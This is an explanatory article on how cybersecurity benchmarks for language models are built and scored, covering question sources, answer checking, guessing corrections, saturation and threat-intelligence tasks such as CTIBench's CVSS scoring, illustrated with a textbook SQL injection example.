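# What cybersecurity benchmarks for language models measure

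## What a security benchmark is and which skills it can test

A cybersecurity benchmark for language models is a fixed set of security questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text or computer code in response to written requests. When developers release a model, they run benchmarks to show how it compares with others. Governments and outside evaluators also run them to find out how much a model would help an attacker or to decide how far to trust it with real work.

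Dozens of benchmarks now cover security. Some are quizzes of a few hundred questions. In others, the model writes software and a script then attacks it. The two kinds measure different things, but readers can easily confuse their results because both are usually scored as a percentage.

### Items, answers and scores

An item is a single question or task. Each item has a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct, and a scoring rule for comparing the model's reply with that answer. The makers then combine the scores on all items into one reported number. For example, an item might ask which weakness lets an attacker alter a database command by typing into a search box, and offer four options. The reference answer is B, "SQL injection", and the scoring rule gives one point for B and nothing for any other reply. A model that scores 170 points on 200 such items has an accuracy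 of 85%.

Most benchmarks score at least partly by exact match with a fixed answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found exact matching in 81.3% of them. Exact matching does not work when many different replies could be right, as with "How would you secure this web shop?" *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes rubrics for such open questions. A rubric sets out a few score levels and what a reply must contain to reach each one. A human marker or a second language model then applies the rubric. For coding tasks, a script can instead run the code and record what happens.

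Small details of the rule can move the number a good deal. On questions with several right options, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, gave credit only when a model picked all of them and nothing else. They also had most of their models answer each multiple-choice question eight times, and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the eight is right. For a question with n answers, c of them right, the formula is

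$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the reported figure is the average over all questions. A model that answers a question correctly in four of eight tries scores 50% on it at k = 1 and 93% at k = 3, on exactly the same eight answers.

Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score is evidence about the ability people want to know about. An 85% on the quiz above would be decent evidence that a model knows the names of weaknesses, but no item on the quiz directly tests whether the model could keep a web shop safe.

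*BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of AI benchmarks, defines a benchmark as data and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. NAAIMES calls a test saturated when the high-scoring models have become too close to tell apart, and at that point the test can no longer be used for comparison.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and ways to check code

Security benchmarks take much of their material from two public catalogues that people outside the field often confuse. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, lists types of mistake. *New to CWE*, an introduction by MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the list, defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Each type has a number. For example, CWE-798 is a password or key written directly into the program, and CWE-89 is SQL injection. Entries also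 include a summary, sample code, possible remedies and known cases from real products, so test writers can turn them into questions and answers with little extra work.

A CVE record describes one such case. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability has one record, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. CVE-2026-9082, for example, is a SQL injection flaw in Drupal, a program many organisations use to run their websites. NIST's *CVE-2026-9082 Detail* (2026), from the US standards agency's vulnerability database, lists the affected versions and identifies the flaw as an instance of CWE-89.

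A benchmark can check the code a model writes for weaknesses using static analysis, which applies rules to the code without running it. A simple rule might flag any place where a program inserts a user's input directly into a database command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, rates the method highly but lists two kinds of error. A tool may raise a false alarm because it doesn't recognise that the program has already validated the input. It may also miss a real flaw when the database command is in an external library whose code the tool cannot read. OWASP's *Static Code Analysis*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, adds that a tool may lack information about whether the server running the code is configured securely. When a benchmark grades code with static analysis, all of these errors can carry over into the model's score.

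A benchmark can also test code by running it. A functional test checks whether the code does its job. For example, when a customer searches their orders for "lamp", their lamp order should come back. A security test tries a known attack, such as typing a hostile string into the same search box, and checks that nobody else's orders appear. Both tests are needed because code that ignores security can pass the functional test, and a search function that always returns nothing will pass the security test. SALLM, a set of 100 Python coding tasks that Siddiq and colleagues draw on, therefore includes test cases for both.

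### One weakness at six levels

Bloom's taxonomy is a scale that educators use to distinguish knowing a fact from being able to do something with it. A committee led by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published it in 1956, and a 2001 revision gave it its present levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. The taxonomy was meant for students, but Siddiq and colleagues applied it to software security to grade language models on all six levels.

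SQL injection is a good example to trace up the scale because it is common and simple enough to show in full. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second among the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVE records.

*Remembering* it means producing the name or number when given the description. The four-option question about the search box tests this skill. A benchmark made of such questions is a recall-based test, because remembered facts are enough to answer them.

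Questions at the next level, *understand*, require an explanation, such as why SQL injection works. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, and the database receives one string that doesn't show who wrote which part. A visitor who types the right punctuation can therefore make the database treat their input as part of the command instead of as data. A correct explanation can be worded in many ways, so exact matching no longer works well for grading.

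At the *apply* level the model has to write a safe query. Suppose a web shop lets logged-in customers search their own orders. A sound answer in Python would be:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?",
    (user, search))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The program passes the command and the two values to the database separately, so a quotation mark in the search text stays an ordinary character. Programmers call this a parameterised query. Functional and security tests can both check the code, and using them together catches the tempting but wrong solution of removing every apostrophe from the input. Removing apostrophes blocks many attacks, but it also makes the program record names such as O'Reilly incorrectly, as MITRE points out.

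To *analyse*, the model starts from somebody else's code and has to find the cause of the trouble:

```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user
         + "' AND product = '" + search + "'")
db.execute(query)
```

If the visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the first apostrophe closes the product name early and the rest becomes a condition that is always true. The database then returns every customer's orders. A full answer traces the input from the search box to the line that joins the strings. In real programs that path can be long, and it may begin somewhere less obvious. In one of MITRE's examples, the hostile text arrives in a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the visitor's browser, which the programmer may have assumed nobody could change. How much of this tracing an item tests depends on the answer it requires. If the model only has to label each sample as vulnerable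 or not, and half the samples are vulnerable, random guessing will get about half of them right without any tracing.

*Evaluate* means to judge a countermeasure, and the right judgment depends on the program. A developer might propose rejecting any search that contains a suspicious character or word. MITRE considers such lists ineffective, because attackers can target unquoted fields or find ways around the forbidden characters. It rates a firewall in front of the application as moderately effective, useful as an emergency measure or an extra layer. Stored procedures, which are queries kept inside the database, help against some attacks but fail if they join strings together. Even a list of permitted characters must include apostrophes and hyphens if it is to accept real surnames, and in SQL a double hyphen turns the rest of a line into a comment.

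The Drupal flaw shows that standard security advice can mislead. Drupal has a layer of code that cleans queries before they reach the database, and "use the framework's own query layer" is normally good advice. In May 2026 Drupal (2026) announced a vulnerability in that layer. On sites that used the PostgreSQL database, visitors could inject commands without logging in. Sites on other databases were not affected by this flaw. A reviewer who approved the design because it followed standard practice would have been wrong about the PostgreSQL sites, and could have discovered the mistake only by examining the layer closely.

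At the top level of the scale, *create*, the model designs a system that resists the attack and limits the damage if it succeeds. For the web shop, a designer could require parameterised queries everywhere and give the search page a database account that can read orders but not delete them. Error messages would reveal nothing about the database's structure. The server would repeat every check that the browser makes, since an attacker controls the browser. MITRE recommends all of these measures, but the designer has to choose among them and combine them to suit a shop with a particular budget and particular customers. A design can't be compared with a single reference answer, so a marker needs a rubric, or somebody has to build the system and attack it.

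The last three levels, which cover analysing, judging and designing the security of a system, can be called higher-order security reasoning. The borders between levels are not entirely firm, because an item's level depends partly on what the model has already seen. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on Drupal's announcement could give the right verdict on that query layer from memory, so an item meant for the fifth level would test only the first. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes the same problem with a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The benchmark's scores are perfectly stable from run to run, but they measure which models were trained on the site.

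Test makers can partly guard against models that have memorised the questions. Siddiq and colleagues took quiz questions from public web pages and online courses and paraphrased them all. This helps against a model that has memorised the exact wording, but much less against one that has memorised the substance of the question. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private, which is safer but makes it harder for outsiders to inspect the test items.

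### Two senses of "application-level"

The term "application-level" has two meanings in this literature, which causes needless confusion. Siddiq and colleagues use "application-level skills" to mean Bloom's third level, the application of knowledge, such as repairing a function or writing one safe query. Ten lines of Python can be enough for such a task. Other researchers call a test application-level when the model has to produce a whole application, such as a web shop with its log-in page, database and payment code, which may take thousands of lines.

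The term *applied task* here means the first of these, a task that uses security knowledge on something concrete. A *whole-application task* is a coding task whose product is a running application or a substantial part of a repository, the full collection of files behind a program. A task's size does not determine its Bloom's level. A model might build an entire shop application by repeating one known safe pattern in fifty places, which only requires applying knowledge. A half-page task about where to put the boundary between two databases can require design judgement. Some tests give the model a complete application and ask only for the flaws in it. The security company XBOW has published 104 web projects for that purpose. They are large, but they are not whole-application tasks because the model builds nothing.

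### The charge against existing benchmarks

Critics say that most security benchmarks test only the lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Siddiq and colleagues sorted existing benchmarks by level and argue that the large ones mostly test recall, that the rest mostly set applied tasks such as finding or fixing a flaw, and that controlled tests of judgement and secure design are missing. Anyone can check what the benchmarks cover by reading the items. Critics also infer that high scores at the lower levels are weak evidence of ability at the higher ones. The criticism matters much only if this inference is right, because quizzes would be enough if models that did well on them also reliably designed secure systems.

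Existing tests fall roughly into six kinds. Multiple-choice tests cover facts about security. Threat-intelligence tests require short answers about attackers and vulnerabilities, such as the CWE number that fits a given CVE record. In two other kinds, the model writes code, with one kind covering short pieces and the other whole applications and repositories. In vulnerability-detection tests, the model decides whether existing code has a flaw. The smallest group requires judgements and designs.

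## Multiple-choice tests of security knowledge

Researchers have tested language models with multiple-choice questions about security since at least 2020, when Hendrycks and colleagues included 100 of them in MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. A hundred questions can't cover much of a field that runs from cryptography to disaster planning. Most researchers who wanted more questions used a language model to write them. The quality of those questions depends on how they are checked, which CyberMetric describes in unusual detail.

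### Making CyberMetric

For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) set out to build 10,000 four-option questions across nine areas of security. They collected more than 100,000 pages of standards, research papers, books and technical specifications. They removed contents pages, pictures and reference lists, then cut the remaining text into chunks of 8,000 tokens (the units in which language models read text), or roughly 6,000 English words. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote ten questions with marked answers for each chunk, producing 11,000 questions in total.

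At ten questions per chunk, 11,000 questions need only 1,100 chunks, or 8.8 million tokens. That is fewer than 90 tokens for each of the 100,000 pages. A page of a technical standard normally holds several hundred, so GPT-3.5 probably saw only part of the collection. Tihanyi and colleagues don't explain how they chose that part.

Another model, Falcon-180B, then removed 1.7% of the questions for bad language or irrelevance, and people spent 30 hours removing a further 2.3%. That left 10,560 questions whose answers nobody had checked. A grammar model found 230 with awkward English. Falcon made a second pass to find questions that make no sense without the source, such as those that begin "According to Figure 1".

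For the answers themselves, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and a model from the French company Mistral whether each marked answer was right. Human experts reviewed everything that these models flagged. The work took more than 200 hours, and many of the flagged questions did turn out to be faulty, in four ways:

- Some had more than one correct option.
- Some had gone out of date. The marked answer to a question about the most popular web server was Apache, which was true in 2015, but by 2024 it was Nginx.
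- Some repeated a mistake in the source, even though the source was a reputable document.
- Some still referred to a missing table or chapter, or to "the author's opinion".

After repairs and deletions, the full set contained 10,000 questions. Experts verified every answer in two smaller sets, CyberMetric-80 and CyberMetric-500. In the full set, they concentrated on the questions the models had flagged, so they could have missed an error that all three models shared. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the 10,000 questions are still faulty, so even a model with perfect knowledge would probably score a few points below 100%.

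### Who writes the questions and who checks them

GPT-4 wrote an easier and a harder version of *SecQA* (Liu, 2023) from a single textbook, and researchers reviewed both.

SecEval, which Guancheng Li and colleagues published in the same year, draws on more varied material, including university course texts, Apple and Windows documentation, and the CWE catalogue. GPT-4 wrote the questions and removed those that were too simple. It then answered the rest with the source text in view, and Li and colleagues dropped any question where the new answer differed from the old one. This doesn't catch mistakes that GPT-4 makes twice, and they describe no human check. The topics are also uneven, with 1,065 questions on system security and 14 on cryptography, so a single cryptography question changes that topic's score by about seven percentage points.

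*CS-Eval* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) relied more on people. Five experts spent a month assembling 4,369 questions in Chinese and English. They adapted existing exam questions by hand, had GPT-4 write others from plain text, and then revised and cross-checked them all. Most questions have fixed options, but some require an open answer, which a language model marks. To limit contamination, GPT-4o regularly rewrites the questions and a person quickly checks the result.

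The largest set is also the most automated. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) had two freely available models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, write questions from security frameworks, hacking write-ups and software manuals, then check the questions and grade them from 0 to 10. The researchers sampled 30,000 questions from those that scored above 8 and had people audit random samples. They also made 240 open-ended questions, and a person verified each one.

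Of the question sets covered in this section, only MMLU's security questions were written without a language model. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, say domain experts wrote them. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, classify MMLU as a collection of student exams, but both descriptions can be true because experts write exams.

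| Test | Questions | Source material | Who wrote and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Computer Security | 100 | Exams | Human experts wrote them |
| SecQA | 210 | One textbook | GPT-4 wrote, researchers reviewed |
| SecEval | 2,126 | Course texts, product documentation, CWE and other frameworks | GPT-4 wrote and checked |
| CS-Eval | 4,369 | Exams, research papers, industry practice | People and GPT-4 wrote, people checked |
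| CyberMetric | 10,000 | Standards, papers, books | GPT-3.5 wrote, models flagged, experts decided |
| RedSage | 30,000 | Frameworks, hacking write-ups, tool manuals | Two models wrote and checked, people audited samples |

Each question gets less human attention as the sets grow. If 200 hours are spread evenly over CyberMetric's 10,000 questions, each gets 72 seconds. At that rate, a set of 30,000 would take 600 hours.

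### What the questions look like

One of Liu's questions asks what a guest wireless network in an office is for. The options are to give visitors unrestricted access to company resources, to offer them a separate and secure network, to replace the main network, or to get around security protocols. Choosing the second takes no training in security. Liu's sample question from the harder version asks for a critical consideration in securing office wireless. The right option, which is also the longest, is to use up-to-date encryption. Two of the wrong ones are to put range ahead of security and to give up wireless altogether.

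CyberMetric has harder items, but some are hard for reasons that have little to do with skill. At most a quarter of the people tested correctly answered "Which document provides the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography?", one of the five questions they found hardest. An engineer who works with elliptic curves every day could miss it without their work suffering, because the answer is easy to look up.

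A multiple-choice item can also require applying knowledge, not just recalling it. In one from Yu and colleagues, a short function fetches a record by its number and returns it without checking that it belongs to the user's own group, so anyone can read other groups' records. The item provides the missing check and asks which of four places in the function it should go. The check reads a field of the fetched record, so it must come after the fetch. It must also come after the lines that handle an empty result, or the program could crash. Only the last place meets both conditions. However, a careful programmer could answer correctly without understanding why the missing check was dangerous.

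In another item from the same set, the model must pick the first abnormal sign in a morning of suspicious activity on an employee's account, which starts at nine o'clock with a login from an unfamiliar device. The correct answer is the earliest event listed, so a model can find it by reading the times, without analyzing the incident.

### People and models on the same questions

Tihanyi and colleagues gave CyberMetric-80 to 30 volunteers recruited through social networks, universities and consulting firms. The volunteers answered from memory. The researchers report an average of 72% for the 19 volunteers with at least a year of security experience, although the individual scores they list for this group average 75%. Nine beginners averaged 47%. The highest score among the volunteers was 89%. GPT-4o scored 96% in 2024, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 90%.

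Ten of the 19 people in the "experienced" group had between one and five years in the field. The five with more than ten years averaged 86%, about ten points below GPT-4o. That gap is much smaller than the one in the headline comparison, but five people are too few for a reliable estimate.

The remaining two volunteers had no experience in security but scored 88% and 84%. The researchers noticed that 92% of their wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's, and both admitted to having used it. Their scores therefore don't count as a human baseline. With help from an early chatbot, they did about as well as people with more than ten years in the field, so a high score presumably isn't enough to show that someone can do security work.

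RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* describes a larger contest at the organisation's 2025 security conference. 279 attendees submitted 2,439 answers to questions from a pool of 625, and 39 language models took the same test. People got nearly 33% wrong, and only two very small models and the first-generation Llama did worse. The models also beat the people in all 21 topics. People got 19% wrong in law, their best topic, while the models averaged 17% wrong in their worst.

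This sample is bigger, but the players were conference-goers who chose to join a game, and RSAC calls them a convenience sample. Nearly half of the conference's attendees have ten or more years of experience, but that figure covers all attendees, not just the players. The average player answered about nine questions, and each question drew about four answers, so the contest measures people as a group much better than it measures any one person or question.

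A third comparison supports the same conclusion. In *SECURE* (2024), a benchmark centred on industrial control systems, seven PhD students averaged 77.3% on 75 questions and seven working professionals averaged 72.2%. Models outscored both groups. With only seven people in each group, the difference between students and professionals may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the questions reward recent study more than practice.

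All three comparisons support the claim that good models remember more security facts than most practitioners do. They are much weaker evidence about who is better at the job, where people can look things up and don't choose from four given answers.

### Professional exams and vendor details

In *CyberCertBench*, the group behind the Cisco study used a wider set of exams (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026). They took practice questions for professional certificates from public exam-preparation websites. The questions cover Cisco networking, products from the firewall company Fortinet, general security of industrial systems, and ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. They tested 45 models on these questions and on two older tests, giving each model five worked examples before every question.

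| Accuracy (%) | CyberMetric-80 | MMLU Computer Security | Cisco | Fortinet industrial | ISA/IEC 62443 | Fortinet products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.8 | 68.0 | 53.0 | 74.4 | 37.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 62.4 |
| Best of 45 models | 100.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 62.4 |

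Scores on CyberMetric-80 are close to the maximum, and scores on MMLU Computer Security are not much lower. But no model scored above 62.4% on the questions about Fortinet's own products, such as which of several routing rules a device applies first. Keppler and colleagues think the reason is the training data, since the web has plenty of general security advice but much less proprietary documentation and few texts of formal standards.

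That is plausible, but part of the shortfall may come from the test. Some questions have several right options, and a model gets no credit unless it picks all of them and no others. Users submit the websites' questions and answers, and they tend to share the ones they found hard or surprising. Keppler and colleagues reviewed every item by hand but cannot rule out remaining errors. GPT-5 beats GPT-3.5 by 18.5 points on Cisco products but by only 1.4 on Fortinet products. Perhaps the newer model had learned almost nothing more about Fortinet, but wrong or outdated answer keys would also produce such a small gain.

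The question sets are also small. On the 141-question set, a score of 62.4% has a margin of error of about eight points either way from sampling alone. The ISA/IEC 62443 set has 53 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model to score above 80% on it, answered just two more correctly than the runners-up.

The "human expert" line in this study is 80%, which is roughly the pass mark for exams such as Cisco's. No person sat these questions. A pass mark is the minimum score an examiner accepts on a real exam, and practitioners might do better or worse on a set of questions that candidates found memorable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025 and developers have released stronger models since, so 62.4% is a result for that generation and not the current limit.

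CyberCertBench leaves the strongest models room to improve mainly by testing rarer facts. Some of the hardest questions require troubleshooting across several products, which is closer to an applied task. But much of the difficulty comes from having to answer without a manual, which an administrator with the same question would consult.

### Recognition, recall and guessing

Recognising the correct answer among four options is easier than free recall, in which a model must produce the answer without help. RSAC reports that model accuracy "drops substantially" when its contest questions are asked without options, but gives no figures. Suryanto and colleagues tested small models in both formats. All the models scored at least 71% on the 30,000 multiple-choice questions, but all except the best three answered only 40% to 51% of the 240 open questions correctly. The two sets contain different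 questions, and a language model marked the open answers, so the missing options may not explain all of this large gap.

Guessing explains some of it. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score $s$ is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \frac{ms - 1}{m - 1}$$

GPT-4o scored 88.9% on the full CyberMetric set. With four options per question, $k$ is (4 × 0.889 − 1) / 3, or about 85%. The model would then answer 8,520 of the 10,000 questions from knowledge and guess on the other 1,480, getting a quarter of those, 370, right by chance.

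The correction is accurate only if the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer. If it can always rule out two options on those questions, its guesses succeed half the time and $k$ falls to about 78%. A model with a confident false belief doesn't guess, so if every wrong answer came from a false belief, there would be no lucky guesses to subtract and $k$ would be 88.9%. The correction is much larger for weak models. A score of 40% on four options implies that the model knows only 20% of the answers.

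Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found a way to measure how much eliminating wrong options helps a model. They take several questions on the same text or topic, put all the options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Five four-option questions make a list of 20, which lowers the chance of guessing all five from about one in a thousand to one in 1.9 million. A model that relied on elimination loses points, while one that knows the answers should not, as long as no other option on the list also fits the question.

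On a reading-comprehension test, the strongest model lost 3 points this way and the weakest lost 24. The length of the list did not cause the losses, because when the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions and kept the list the same length, every text model scored at least as well as it had on the original format. None of the eight benchmarks they converted is about security. If the same pattern holds for security quizzes, they overstate the ability of weak models more than that of strong ones, and the real differences between models are larger than their scores show.

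A model can sometimes choose the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues asked models to choose an answer from the options alone and then to guess what the question had been. In one of their examples, the options are foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it could work out that the question is probably about recycling, which is close to answering it as intended. The researchers count only the shortcut as a flaw. Their audit covered 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, but no dedicated security test. Still, Liu's guest-network item looks vulnerable, since only one of its options describes something a sensible company would want.

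The format also guarantees that a correct answer is on the list, which isn't true of real security questions. An ordinary accuracy score therefore doesn't measure whether a model can recognize that every listed answer is wrong. When Eltahir and colleagues removed some correct answers from the pooled lists and allowed the reply "none", seven of the eight open-weight models still picked a listed answer for at least 87% of the questions that no longer had a correct one.

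### Low scores that are not ignorance

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 5% on every version of CyberMetric, probably because it worded its replies in a way that the marking script could not read, so the script counted them as wrong. The score can't be a measure of what the model knows. Random guessing would score about 25%, and over 10,000 questions it would nearly always land within a point of that. To score 4.8% by choosing wrong answers, Phi-3-mini would have to know most of the right ones and avoid them. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues also cite a self-reported score of 70.9% on the whole of MMLU for a related version of the model. Tihanyi and colleagues do not explain the low score.

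Phi-3-mini is the clearest case but probably not the only one. In the same study, Llama 3 8B scored 36% on the full set in its raw form and 71% after Meta had trained it to follow instructions. Models pick up most of their factual knowledge before that stage, so much of the gain probably comes from answering in the expected form. Suryanto and colleagues avoid this problem for raw models by comparing the probability the model assigns to each option, so there is no written reply to misread. With that method and five worked examples, they measured 84% on CyberMetric-500 for the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B, the next release. The two versions differ, but a jump from 36% to 84% in one minor release would be hard to explain by knowledge alone.

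Worked examples alone can change a score substantially. When Liu added five sample questions and answers to the prompt for the easier test, Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 49% to 89%, while Vicuna-13B fell from 76% to 40%. Five examples can't change a model's knowledge of computer security that much, so the scores must partly measure something else.

In the Cisco study, a Phi-3 model that could also read images often gave only one letter on "choose two" questions. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues also let models reason step by step before answering, which raised Phi-3-medium's score by more than ten points but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by more than five. It is therefore safest to compare two models' scores on the same quiz when the same people ran both with the same instructions. Even then, it is worth checking the raw replies behind a very low score.

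### Saturation

SecQA was already saturated, at least for the leading models, when Liu published it in December 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 99% on the easier version and 98% on the harder one. Liu suggests that GPT-4 may have had an advantage on questions it wrote, but that doesn't explain why the older GPT-3.5 did as well on the harder version.

CyberMetric-80 took a little longer to saturate. In the results from Keppler and colleagues, 26 of the 45 models score 95% or more, which means at most four wrong answers out of 80. The ranking no longer makes much sense. Qwen2.5 7B, which can run on a good laptop, ties with GPT-5, and both beat Qwen3 235B, a newer model more than thirty times the size of Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has the only perfect score.

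The highest score on MMLU Computer Security is 91%, which nominally leaves room for improvement, but contamination makes the scores hard to interpret because the questions have been online for years. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues compared MMLU scores with scores on less familiar Cisco questions and found that Qwen2, Mistral Large 2 and especially Phi-3 dropped much more on the Cisco questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. They take this as a possible sign that the first three had trained on the test, though they are careful not to accuse anyone. The Cisco questions may instead be harder, and weaker models may lose more on hard questions. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

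Benchmark designers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, but they can also remove the easy ones. In CyberCertBench, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer dropped every certificate question that at least two of three small models could answer, which cut the sets by about half. Accuracy fell for every model, only slightly for the best ones and by 25 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Ministral 3B, one of the three small models, fell from 62% to 18%, but that figure means little because the filter removed most of the questions the model could answer.

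Pooling the options, as Eltahir and colleagues do, requires no new questions and no deletions. Fewer models get a whole group right when the group is larger, so enlarging the groups can make the same questions harder again as models improve. The method suits reading passages and exam topics well. A security quiz would need some care because many of its answers fit more than one question. For example, "Use multi-factor authentication" is good advice against half a dozen attacks.

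### The case for keeping these tests

Multiple-choice tests cost little to write and almost nothing to mark, and two laboratories using the same script will give the same replies the same marks. The tests can also cover many topics. CS-Eval, for example, divides security into 42 subcategories. Building 42 realistic simulations and having people judge the results for every new model would be too expensive.

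A broad, inexpensive quiz can show that something has gone wrong in a model's training. Yu and colleagues found that SecGPT-13B, a model with extra training on security text, averaged 47% on their test, while a general chat model from the same family without that training averaged 71%. Further work found that some of the security text was of poor quality and that the extra training had made the model worse at following instructions.

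Models still have some gaps in their security knowledge, as the Fortinet and ISA/IEC 62443 results show. Multiple-choice tests can be designed to locate these gaps. For example, *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) bases its questions on a framework of 345 separate points of knowledge.

A wrong answer to a well-made question can be more informative than a right one. One CyberMetric question asks how often people should change their passwords. For decades the standard advice was about every 30 days, and many models repeat it. NIST now advises against routine changes and recommends a new password only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one, partly because people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. A model that answers correctly may know nothing else about running a secure login system, but one that answers incorrectly is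 likely to give a company outdated advice, assuming the scoring script read its reply correctly.

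## Threat-intelligence tests and other tests with short answers

*CTIConnect* (2025), a benchmark for models that can search threat intelligence, defines it as evidence-based knowledge about existing or emerging attacks that helps organisations prepare for them. Much of an analyst's work is turning prose into standard labels for the type of weakness behind a new flaw, its severity, the techniques an attacker used and the group responsible. These labels suit test makers because they are short and somebody has usually published the correct ones. A model that must write the label itself also can't find it by ruling out wrong options, as it can on a multiple-choice test.

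### The five tasks in CTIBench

The usual reference point is *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-4, on five tasks.

| Task | Input | Required output | Items | Scoring rule | Best result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Question with four options | One letter | 2,500 | Accuracy | 71% |
| Root cause | Description of a CVE | One CWE number | 1,000 | Accuracy | 72% |
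| Severity | Description of a CVE | CVSS vector | 1,000 | Average error in the severity score | 1.09 |
| Attack techniques | Description of malware, with a list of techniques | Set of technique numbers | 60 | F1 score | 0.64 |
| Threat actor | Report with the names removed | Name of the group | 50 | Share correct, and share at least plausible | 52% and 86% |

Most of the multiple-choice questions come from the CWE catalogue or from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Many test details an analyst would look up, such as which of four tools can use PowerShell to find email accounts. When Alam and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, GPT-4's score rose by less than a point and Llama 3 8B's fell by more than five. The researchers suspect that the questions mostly test memory of facts, which reasoning can't supply.

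For the root-cause task, the model must choose among more than 900 CWE entries, and only the exact number earns credit.

In the technique task, one sample text describes Janicab, a malicious program for Macs. Janicab records audio, takes screenshots, uses the system's scheduler to keep running, and gets past security checks with a valid Apple developer ID. The correct answer is the four ATT&CK numbers for these behaviours. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model finds. If a model lists three techniques for Janicab and two are correct, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, which gives an F1 of 0.57.

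Answers that name a threat actor are hard to mark because the same group often has several names. A marking program therefore follows published lists of aliases, and GPT-4 got credit for answering "OilRig" when the key said "CHRYSENE". The program also follows links between related groups and marks any resulting match as plausible. For example, GPT-4 got a "plausible" mark for naming APT35 as the group in a report on MuddyWater, another group with Iranian origins. The search has no limit on the number of links, so "plausible" can be a loose standard, and the 52% is the safer figure to quote.

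### Scoring one severity prediction

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns eight properties of a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. A vector lists the eight values as abbreviations separated by slashes. For example, a vector that begins with AV:N/AC:L describes a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network (AV:N) with a simple attack (AC:L). Suppose its other six values mean that the attack requires no account on the system (PR:N) and no action by a user (UI:N). The damage stays within the affected component's security scope (S:U), but the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is severe (C:H, I:H, A:H).

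Version 3.1 of the standard assigns a number to each value. When the scope is unchanged and there is some impact, the score is

$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A high impact counts as 0.56, so the first part is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The second part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

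Suppose a model gets everything right except that it answers that the attacker needs low privileges. The value for PR falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the second part falls to 2.84. The sum is 8.71, the score is 8.8, and the error is 1.0. CTIBench averages such errors over the 1,000 items, so the best result of 2024, 1.09, corresponds to roughly one mistake of this size per flaw. This mistake is serious in practice because it describes a flaw that any stranger on the network can exploit as one that requires an account.

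The same answer would score zero under a rule that required the whole vector to match. AthenaBench, the successor to CTIBench, divides the error by 7.7 and subtracts the result from one, which gives this answer a score of 87%.

An error of zero doesn't guarantee a correct vector either. The formula weights the three kinds of damage equally, so a flaw that only leaks data and a flaw that only crashes the server both score 7.5 if the other values match those above. A model that confuses the two loses no points, although the company would have to respond quite differently to each.

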